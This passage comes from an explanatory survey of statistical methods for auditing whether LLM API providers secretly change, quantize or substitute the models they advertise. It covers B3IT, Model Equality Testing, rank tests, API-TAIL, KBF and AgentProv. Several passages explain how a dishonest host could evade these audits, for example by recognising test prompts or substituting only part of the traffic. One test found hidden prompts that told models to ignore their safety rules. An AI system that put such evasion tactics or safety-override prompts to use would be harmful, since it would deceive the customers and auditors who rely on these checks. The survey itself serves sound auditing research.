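A large S also doesn't necessarily mean that users got different answers, because the formula gives a very unlikely token the same weight as the most likely one. In one case at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. The likely cause was a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

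No provider confirmed any of the changes the team asked about. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which sends 800 short requests at a time, usually every few hours, and compares the answers with an earlier set. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change in an endpoint at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

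The same system monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025. It detected no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but flagged DeepInfra at nearly every check. DeepInfra probably didn't update the model several times a day, and may instead have been sending requests to a varying mix of machines. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish a change from constant instability.

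### Prompts with tied answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They reached 710, of which 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Chauvin and a larger team therefore developed a second method, B3IT, which they present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

B3IT uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely answer. A model gives each token a score, z, and at temperature T the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e^((z₁ − z₂)/T). Tokens with equal scores are therefore equally likely at any temperature above zero.

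Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need roughly 300,000 requests to notice. At T = 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, which the auditor would notice after a few requests. If the first token had already led by 2 points, it would have been chosen practically every time at T = 0.001 both before and after the update, and the auditor would see no difference.

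The paper proves this in general for small changes, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

In this formula, h is the direction in which the weights change, J describes how the scores respond, and Σ describes how much the chosen token varies between requests. If k is the number of tokens tied for the top score, then as T → 0:

- SNR²(h) → 0 if k = 1;
- SNR²(h) → ∞ if k ≥ 2, for almost every direction h.

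The team calls this a phase transition. With a single leading token, Σ shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, faster than 1/T² grows, so a small change becomes undetectable. With a tie, Σ approaches a fixed value while 1/T² grows without limit. For two tied tokens, the formula reduces to (d₁ − d₂)²/(4T²), where d₁ and d₂ are the rates at which the two scores shift, so halving the temperature quadruples the result. If a change shifts both scores equally, the tie remains and the result is zero.

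Scores that are nearly equal often behave like ties, although in theory two scores should almost never be exactly equal. This happens because computers store scores with limited precision and the rounding varies with server load.

The theory describes temperatures approaching zero, whereas B3IT normally runs at exactly zero. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that, on many providers' endpoints, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls, then jumps to a different value at zero. Special code for temperature zero may be responsible, but Chauvin has no firm explanation. The theorem therefore explains why B3IT should work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

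### Finding border inputs and testing them

The auditor looks for border inputs, which are prompts that can produce more than one answer even at temperature zero. To find them, the auditor sends thousands of very short prompts, most of them a single token, three times each at that temperature and keeps any that produces different answers. Three tries will catch a border input 75% of the time if it has two equally likely answers. The paper shows that three is the cheapest number of tries unless more than three-quarters of all prompts are border inputs. The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline.

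To check for a change later, the auditor resends the same prompts and compares the answers. Suppose a border input has two equally likely answers and the auditor sends it ten times. An unchanged model gives ten identical answers with probability 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%, because the first answer can be either token and the other nine must match it. After an update that breaks the tie, the model will give ten identical answers almost every time. Ten tokens therefore give a test with high power and a low false-alarm rate, though an auditor who ran it daily would get a false alarm about once every 17 months.

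This calculation holds only if the tie is even. If the baseline split is 80 to 20, an unchanged model gives ten identical answers about 11% of the time, which is one reason to take 50 baseline samples.

The team used five border inputs in its experiments and sent each one three times. When an input's two possible output tokens are equally likely, all three answers match a quarter of the time, so a match on one input is weak evidence of a change. The team therefore averaged the total variation distance over the five inputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Three identical answers are at a distance of 0.5 from an even baseline, and all five inputs will reach that distance by chance in only one of 1,024 tests on average.

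On TinyChange, this time with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's $2.20 covers all 15 requests every hour. The comparable cost for log probability tracking is about $1.40 rather than $0.14, so an auditor gives up little by doing without log probabilities.

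### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

The team searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Using 2,000 prompts, and paying for some reasoning where a model would not answer without it, raised this to 78%. About 69% had at least five, the number B3IT normally uses.

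Whether border inputs can be found seems to depend as much on an endpoint's serving system as on its model. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, the team found 60 border inputs for DeepSeek V3.2 at Parasail but none at DeepSeek itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found dozens at Anthropic but none at Amazon. The endpoints with none may run software that rounds the same way regardless of load, which would give the same answer every time at temperature zero.

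The team monitored 53 endpoints from that earlier group once a day for 23 days around January 2026. It counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, which has about twice as many parameters.

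Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The host Together had redirected its requests for that model to DeepSeek V3.1 on 23 January, and the team suggests that the other two hosts did something similar, but it has no direct evidence of this. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability survey, but the period was short and the two surveys used different endpoints and thresholds.

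### Limits of the two methods

Neither method runs as published on some of the most capable current models. OpenAI says developers must omit the temperature and log probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting and warns that some values return an error.

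Claude Fable 5.2 also always thinks before it answers, so a request with a small token limit can end before any text appears. This removes most of the saving from asking for one token. If each answer needed 200 tokens of thinking, B3IT's 15 requests an hour would cost about $1,050 a year at Fable's price of $40 per million output tokens. Running them daily instead would cost about $44 a year, but the tests would lose much of their sensitivity without control of the temperature.

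A provider can also obstruct the tests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts, since few customers send a lone "x" every hour, and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The argument about reputation is reasonable for a large company but weaker for an obscure reseller.

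Changes that affect few requests, like Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks, are also hard to catch. Both methods use only the start of the answer, and a provider could make a model stop sooner at busy times without changing the first token.

When a test raises an alarm, it doesn't show what caused it. New hardware, an edited system prompt and a cheaper model can all look alike, and some of these changes make no difference to users. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because even a small one can affect whether research is reproducible. They suggest that when the cheap test detects a change, more expensive tests can be run to identify it.

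Both methods need a baseline from before the change, and the auditor needs a new one after each change. Leshin and colleagues note that B3IT may also need new border inputs, though finding them cost less than a cent per endpoint in the live trial. *KBF* (2026), a paper on identifying the models that resellers serve, leaves both methods out of its comparison because an auditor can't easily collect a stable history of the claimed model from a reseller's endpoint.

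## Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model

Change detectors miss a model that was wrong from the start. If the claimed model is open-weight, an auditor can catch this by running a reference copy and comparing its answers with the endpoint's. A small model needs only one graphics processor (GPU), but a large one may need more hardware than the auditor has. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official guide to Kimi K2, in which the smallest setup for long inputs uses 16 GPUs. An auditor without that hardware can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference, but then has to trust the developer.

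### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the audit as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and the reference copy, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The auditor then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact repeats would take an enormous sample. The test instead lines up two answers and counts the positions where they match. Statisticians call a similarity measure of this kind a kernel, k. The distance between the two sources is

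D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and E is an average. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages are equal and D is zero.

For the tenant's question about a deposit, we can compare only the first word of each answer. The reference copy begins with "No" 50% of the time, "It" 30% and "Yes" 20%, so two of its answers match with probability 0.38. If the endpoint's figures are 65%, 20% and 15%, two of its answers match with probability 0.485, and one answer from the endpoint matches one from the reference copy with probability 0.415. D is then 0.38 + 0.485 − 2 × 0.415 = 0.035.

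To get a p-value, the auditor compares this distance with the distances between 1,000 pairs of batches drawn from the reference copy alone.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Those simulations compared tokens, but most APIs return plain text, so the auditor has to compare character by character, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the character version always detected a model from another family and 4-bit quantization. It detected 8-bit quantization only 7% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

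In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models. It treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The Llama models tested are obsolete, and the results don't show how the companies behave today.

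The failures also did not establish that anyone had substituted a model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which sounds damning. But its answers were also less varied than the reference copy's, and a lower temperature would have that effect too. Gao and colleagues had requested a temperature of 1 and could not check that they got it. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team shared no results with any provider before publication.)

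### The rank of one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic. The auditor runs the reference copy on their own machine and generates 100 answers to each prompt.

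The auditor scores all 101 answers and sorts them, breaking ties at random. If they all come from the same model with the same settings, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. The auditor records its rank as a number between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's model and settings match the trusted copy's, its ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly across that range.

The score is the average logarithm of each token's position in the reference copy's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If an answer's four tokens stood first, first, third and first, the score is the average of the natural logarithms of 1, 1, 3 and 1, which is 0.27. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the reference copy considers less likely, which raises its scores and pushes their ranks towards 1. A lower temperature pushes the ranks towards 0. Uneven ranks therefore show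 that something differs, and their direction suggests what. Evenly spread ranks are weaker evidence that the provider is honest, because two models could use different words and still get similar scores.

To measure the unevenness, the auditor puts the n ranks in order, from r₁ to rₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a test statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, which falls just short of significance at the 5% level. A hundred prompts with ranks skewed as high would give a clearly significant result.

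Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute between 0 and 100%, and averaged the rank test's power over that range. Flagging endpoints at random would score 0.05. For three small models stored in 4 bits, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, somewhat better than Model Equality Testing. For 8-bit copies it was practically useless, scoring 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. It easily detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

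Checks on real services show that a trivial difference can trigger a test. Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face every time, and the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service had been dropping the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing's rate fell to 21%. Moving an unchanged model to a different type of GPU also raised that test's false-alarm rate to about 14% for two of the three models, above the 5% the researchers had set.

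### Cai and colleagues' case against software tests

Cai and colleagues tested several methods against providers trying to escape detection, and most of the methods failed to detect quantization. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model tried to tell the original from an 8-bit copy and were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks did little better at detecting quantization. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

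Detection was even harder when only some of the answers came from the substitute. Model Equality Testing had some power against fully quantized 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. This is because D is proportional to p², where p is the fraction of answers that come from the substitute. In the deposit example, a 20% mixture would cut D from 0.035 to 0.0014.

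Log probabilities were the strongest software evidence the team found, since they change even when the model is quantized. An auditor can compare the values an endpoint returns with those of the reference copy. But the values also shifted when the team changed the GPU or the serving software. A provider can also stop returning them, or return correct ones only when it suspects an audit. Comparing whole answers at temperature zero did not work, because the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones over 100 questions.

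The team concluded that no software method could reliably audit a determined provider, and saw more promise in secure hardware, which needs the provider's cooperation. Its experiments support that judgement well for quantization and small mixtures. But most of the tests it tried compare an endpoint with a single reference setup, and some of their difficulties come from using only one.

### Honest hosts run the same model differently

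A host chooses the temperature, precision, reasoning effort and system prompt, and may also add other sampling rules. Top-p and top-k cutoffs discard the least likely tokens. Presence and repetition penalties make the model less likely to reuse words. A host can make any of these choices and still be serving the named model, unless it has promised otherwise.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly these choices disrupt existing tests of services for coding agents, where the provider controls most of the settings. They served Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate ways. Model Equality Testing and the rank test flagged the honest service in every audit where reasoning was switched off. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) found that a different test can also reject an honest endpoint when the model's configuration has been overridden.

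Collecting more data makes this worse. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default setup, their own measures of the agent's behaviour flagged 23.7% of the services after one batch of tasks and 37.0% after four. The services did differ from the default setup, so a larger sample was more likely to reveal the difference, which was then mistaken for evidence of a substitute.

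A wider margin doesn't solve the problem either, because three of the legitimate changes moved the agent's behaviour further than three alterations to the weights did. A margin wide enough to pass every honest service missed all three altered models. A better approach is to compare the endpoint with each permitted setup and flag it only if none fits. This removed most of the false alarms, but Model Equality Testing then did worse than guessing on one altered model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed.

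Lu and colleagues therefore combine several kinds of evidence, and an endpoint passes only if a single permitted setup explains all of it. Their method kept false alarms within the limit in all 18 settings they tried, with an average AUC above 0.99. It needs a list of permitted setups, which few providers publish.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same idea to look for a small share of substituted answers. Its premise is that a legitimate change in settings, such as a higher temperature, shifts all of the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look wrong at any temperature. The method corrects for the general shift and counts the odd answers that remain.

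The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and collects the text of the answers. The auditor then runs each answer through the reference copy, which calculates the probability of every possible next token at each position. This calculation happens on the auditor's own machine, so the endpoint only has to return text.

A token's surprisal, s, is the negative of its log probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Its expected value, H, is high where many continuations are plausible and low where one is almost certain. The score for an answer compares the total surprisal with what the reference copy would expect, in units of the usual variation:

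z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each position. In the deposit example, the first token has an expected surprisal of 1.03 and a variance of 0.133. If an answer had 30 tokens like this and each was 0.2 more surprising than expected on average, the total excess would be 6 and the usual variation about 2, so z would be 3. The scaling lets an auditor compare a short factual answer with a long inventive one.

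#### Aligning the temperature

The scores depend on the temperature at which the auditor calculates the probabilities. Suppose an honest host runs at 0.5 and the auditor assumes 1. In the 30-token example, the host's answers will look too predictable, with an average z of about −1.8, and a substituted answer will need to be much less predictable to stand out. If the host uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, honest answers will look too unpredictable.

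API-TAIL tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z scores sum to nearly zero. The fitted temperature also absorbs part of the effect of penalties, cutoffs and default prompts, and it can absorb a little of the effect of substituting another model. In one set of tests, mixing in 10% of another model's answers moved it from about 0.50 to 0.57.

Without this step, the method had no power in three of the four main comparisons, because its threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once.

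#### Counting the tail

The auditor next counts K, the number of answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about 0.3 of 200 honest answers would exceed 3 on average. In real settings, more honest answers exceed 3, so the auditor needs a threshold that allows for them.

Mei and colleagues ran the reference copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. The threshold was 5 to 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 5% for any configuration in the pool, but it could be higher for one outside it.

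The test's results depend on what the pool includes. The developer's own Qwen endpoint appears to use a presence penalty of about 1.5, and when the team left penalties out of the pool, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

#### Results on live endpoints

The team collected answers through OpenRouter from 26 endpoints that it considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. It tested answers of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5 and answers of up to 400 tokens at each host's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 3.5% for Qwen and 6.9% for Gemma, within the team's limit of 10%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

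To measure statistical power, the team replaced about 10% of the answers (about 20 for 200 requests) with answers from a substitute model. The table gives the chance that API-TAIL flagged the mixture.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
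| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test, calibrated on the same pool of configurations, had zero power against the closest substitutes in the short-answer tests. The pool was much broader than either method was designed for.

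API-TAIL almost completely missed one substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, which is the previous release of the claimed model and the same size. When its developer served it at default settings with long answers, power was zero at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and only 7% at 25%. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the same model from an outside host was much easier to detect, so the developer's settings are probably the cause. API-TAIL counts only answers that are too surprising, so any settings that kept the older model's text predictable would hide it, and a dishonest host could choose such settings.

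### How far API-TAIL answers the objections

API-TAIL answers two of Cai and colleagues' objections well. It can detect a 10% mixture of a clearly different model for a few cents, and differences in software and hardware between honest hosts rarely cause false alarms. It also doesn't need log probabilities from the provider.

API-TAIL doesn't answer the objection about quantization. Its pool of legitimate configurations includes copies with reduced precision, so the method deliberately tolerates them. The team had set aside ten other endpoints that served 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Three of these served 4-bit Qwen, and API-TAIL flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. A customer who pays for 16-bit weights and gets 4-bit ones would probably not find out from this test. One Qwen host documents that it adds a system prompt. API-TAIL flagged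 it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, although the host may well be serving the right weights.

The team also did not test a provider who knew the method and tried to defeat it. Such a provider would be harder to catch, although the ordinary prompts make an audit difficult to recognise. The genuine answers in the simulated mixtures came from the auditor's own copy at default settings, not from live hosts, so the test's power could be lower in practice. The team labelled 26 hosts "honest" based on the hosts' own documentation and a short check of their settings, so some of them could have been secretly substituting a few answers.

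The paper lists a company affiliation, TokenRhythm Technologies, but doesn't state what the company sells or whether it has a stake in the results. Replication by a group without commercial ties would be valuable, particularly on newer models and by auditors who don't know in advance which endpoints serve the model they advertise.

### Why hosts of the same model get different scores

Several organisations have publicly compared hosts by running the same benchmark on each. A benchmark gives weaker evidence than a statistical test about which model a host is serving, but better evidence about whether the service works. Hosts have sometimes explained the differences in scores.

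In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at different hosts on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the median score was 93.3% at six of the hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. After fixes, Azure and Groq both reached 93.3%.

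Azure's weights were apparently fine, but customers who had asked for high effort weren't getting it, and Azure fixed this only after the comparison appeared. Someone who had seen only Azure's first score might have suspected that it was serving a cheaper model.

Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, publishes its own test for hosts. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company said that Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The first version of the test focused on tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to run a search. A tool call has to follow an exact format, so a small fault can make it fail completely.

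Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the later version, which has six parts. The first checks that the host enforces the required sampling settings, and a host must pass it before going further. The other five test reading text in images, harder questions about images, mathematics with very long answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose caching faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it takes far more computing time than a 200-request audit.

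Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd scores users reported. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. The company has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests.

*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account on the vLLM project's site, explains a large gap between Moonshot's API and a local copy of the same model. On Moonshot's test of about 4,000 requests, the API made 1,286 successful tool calls. The engineer downloaded the model, ran it under vLLM and got 218.

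The software had three faults. It left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. It also turned empty messages into a list and printed the list's brackets in the prompt. Finally, it discarded valid tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the expected format. Fixes, mainly to the first two, raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000.

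About 300 calls still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with extra software that restricts which tokens the model can produce, but vLLM had no equivalent. The official service therefore includes more than the published weights. An auditor who downloads the weights and runs them carelessly could have a faulty reference copy, and would then flag hosts that set the model up properly.

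*The Benchmark Gap*, a post by Fireworks that also advertises its service, describes similar problems from a host's side. When Fireworks launched Kimi K2.5, some customers' software sent an empty field for the model's earlier reasoning, which put the word "None" in the prompt and interfered with the model's output. Under heavy load, the model sometimes stopped mid-reasoning and never called the tool. At launch, overloaded servers also returned blank answers marked as successful, so customers' software didn't try again. Fireworks lets customers change Moonshot's recommended sampling settings, which it uses as defaults, whereas Moonshot rejects requests that change them.

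A service can also score well on short questions and still have faults that matter in longer work. Wu and colleagues at Tencent had seven hosted DeepSeek services write long passages 20 times each, and used a trusted endpoint to score how far each passage departed from what the model would normally write. Neither the average departure nor the worst ones were closely related to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But services whose worst passages were very unusual did worse on Terminal-Bench as the tasks exposed them to more of the model's output. Seven services are too few to settle the matter, but a plausible explanation is that one bad stretch among hundreds of steps can ruin a long task, and such a stretch usually won't occur during a short question.

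## Identifying closed models and resellers' substitutes

Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights secret, so an auditor can't run a reference copy. The next best reference is the developer's own endpoint, which the auditor can use to check resellers (companies that sell access to other companies' models).

### Asking a model its name

The obvious check is to ask the model what it is, but models sometimes give the wrong name. *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results of asking 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, but the median model's error rate was below 1%, so a minority of models produced most of the errors. Nearly all of Kimi K2.5's wrong answers named Claude.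 Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese.

Substitution probably doesn't explain these errors. The survey left out hosts that seemed to add hidden prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake on Anthropic's own API too. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, suggests two more likely causes. Training text contains many conversations with well-known assistants, and some developers train their models on a rival's outputs.

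The error rate also depends on how one asks. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model was evasive. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, possibly because the developer trained the newer model more thoroughly on its own name.

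A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that the provider substituted another model. A correct name is also weak evidence that it didn't, because a system prompt can supply the name.

### LLMmap's eight questions

A model's output can help identify it even when it gives the wrong name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that Phi-3-mini's output identified it as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium's output correctly identified it as Phi. LLMmap uses quirks like this as a fingerprint. The team designed it for security testers who want to know which model an app runs on, and auditors later adopted it.

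A good fingerprinting question gets very different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model under different system prompts and settings. The team wrote about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's training, harmful requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. Harmful requests work well because each model tends to refuse in its own words, whatever the system prompt. The team then used a search to pick the eight questions that worked best together.

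A small neural network reads the eight answers and names the model. The team trained it on simulated apps with many combinations of system prompt and temperature so that it would ignore those differences. In tests on 42 model versions, it named the right one more than 95% of the time. A second version of the tool turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a database, so an auditor can add new models without retraining the network.

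The first version always picks a name from its list, so it will be wrong if the real model isn't there. The eight questions are also fixed and rather odd, which makes them easy for a reseller to recognise.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF*, published in May 2026, tests an endpoint with factual questions that have numerical answers. Moderately obscure questions distinguish models best, because one model gives the same answer every time while others often answer differently. That answer can be wrong, since the test checks whether the endpoint's answer matches the reference model's. Easy questions don't distinguish models because nearly every model gets them right, and on very obscure ones a model guesses a different number each time.

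In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to these in-between questions 84% to 93% of the time. The other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

The auditor first collects such questions from the official endpoint, then asks them there again to measure how often the official model's answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers changed on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because 3 is a small count, the method uses a cautious upper limit of about 4.4% for the true rate. The auditor then calculates how likely it is, at that rate, that at least as many answers would differ as the reseller's did, and flags the reseller if the probability is below 5%. With 224 questions, the reseller is flagged if 16 or more answers differ.

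The team tested KBF on 16 commercial endpoints, using each in turn as the claimed model and others as the substitute. It left out substitutes from a higher price tier than the claimed model, since a cheating reseller has little reason to use them. KBF detected all 155 remaining substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints. A sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%. Another 28 genuine tests in September 2026 also produced no alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

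KBF also stayed accurate when the system prompt and temperature changed. Across six setups, including a customer support role and a medical one, it made no errors in 30 tests of genuine models and 60 tests of substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of the same 30 genuine cases, and Model Equality Testing flagged 29. The KBF team chose the setups and ran the competing software itself, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the differences are large.

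Preparing the method's questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and one audit of a reseller's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The auditor can keep generating new questions, so a reseller can't pass by memorising a list.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Added system prompts can make honest providers fail tests that compare text, which is partly why Wang and colleagues published AgentProv in August 2026. They demonstrated the problem in 15 tests on five small open-weight models, adding one of three system prompts in each test: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer service prompt of about 50 tokens. Every alarm was false because the weights stayed the same.

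| Method | False alarms in 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 10 |
| Rank test | 8 |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 3 |
| AgentProv | 1 |

A single space was enough to make Model Equality Testing flag three of the five models.

AgentProv identifies a model by which tools it chooses, not by the text it writes. The auditor might ask a model to send an email and offer it Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo tools that all do the same job. Training gives models stable preferences among such tools, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. The auditor gives the model 20 tasks of this kind, 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools.

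The test then compares how often the two endpoints chose each tool. Suppose the official model picks Gmail 70% of the time, Outlook 20% and Yahoo 10%, and the reseller's model picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.09 and 0, which add up to 0.18. AgentProv combines these sums over the 20 tasks. It then uses random reshuffling, as in the change detectors described earlier, to decide whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

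Wang and colleagues compared 36 open-weight models with one another, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs without flagging any model as different from itself. It also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models. When the team bought access to the same nine models through OpenRouter, all of them matched those on OpenAI's own endpoint. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

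Imitating a model's preferences was hard. GPT-4o-mini failed the test even when told how GPT-4o chooses tools. In a separate experiment, a small model retrained to copy a larger one's choices passed on the tasks it had trained on but failed on new ones. An auditor should therefore keep some tasks private.

The easier way to evade AgentProv is to substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. AgentProv failed to detect GPT-4o-mini when half of the requests went to GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4, it missed a mixture in which the cheaper model answered 60% of requests. A reseller could therefore get most of the savings from substitution and still pass the test.

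### Resellers in academic research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't sell access everywhere, and their prices are high for many students and researchers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, the resellers that fill this gap. These resellers buy access on their own accounts, don't document where requests go, and sell in regions that the developers exclude.

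The team started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had public code. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those 92 used a shadow API. The team searched GitHub for other projects that used the same API addresses, then repeated the search with any new addresses in those projects until it found no more. It identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

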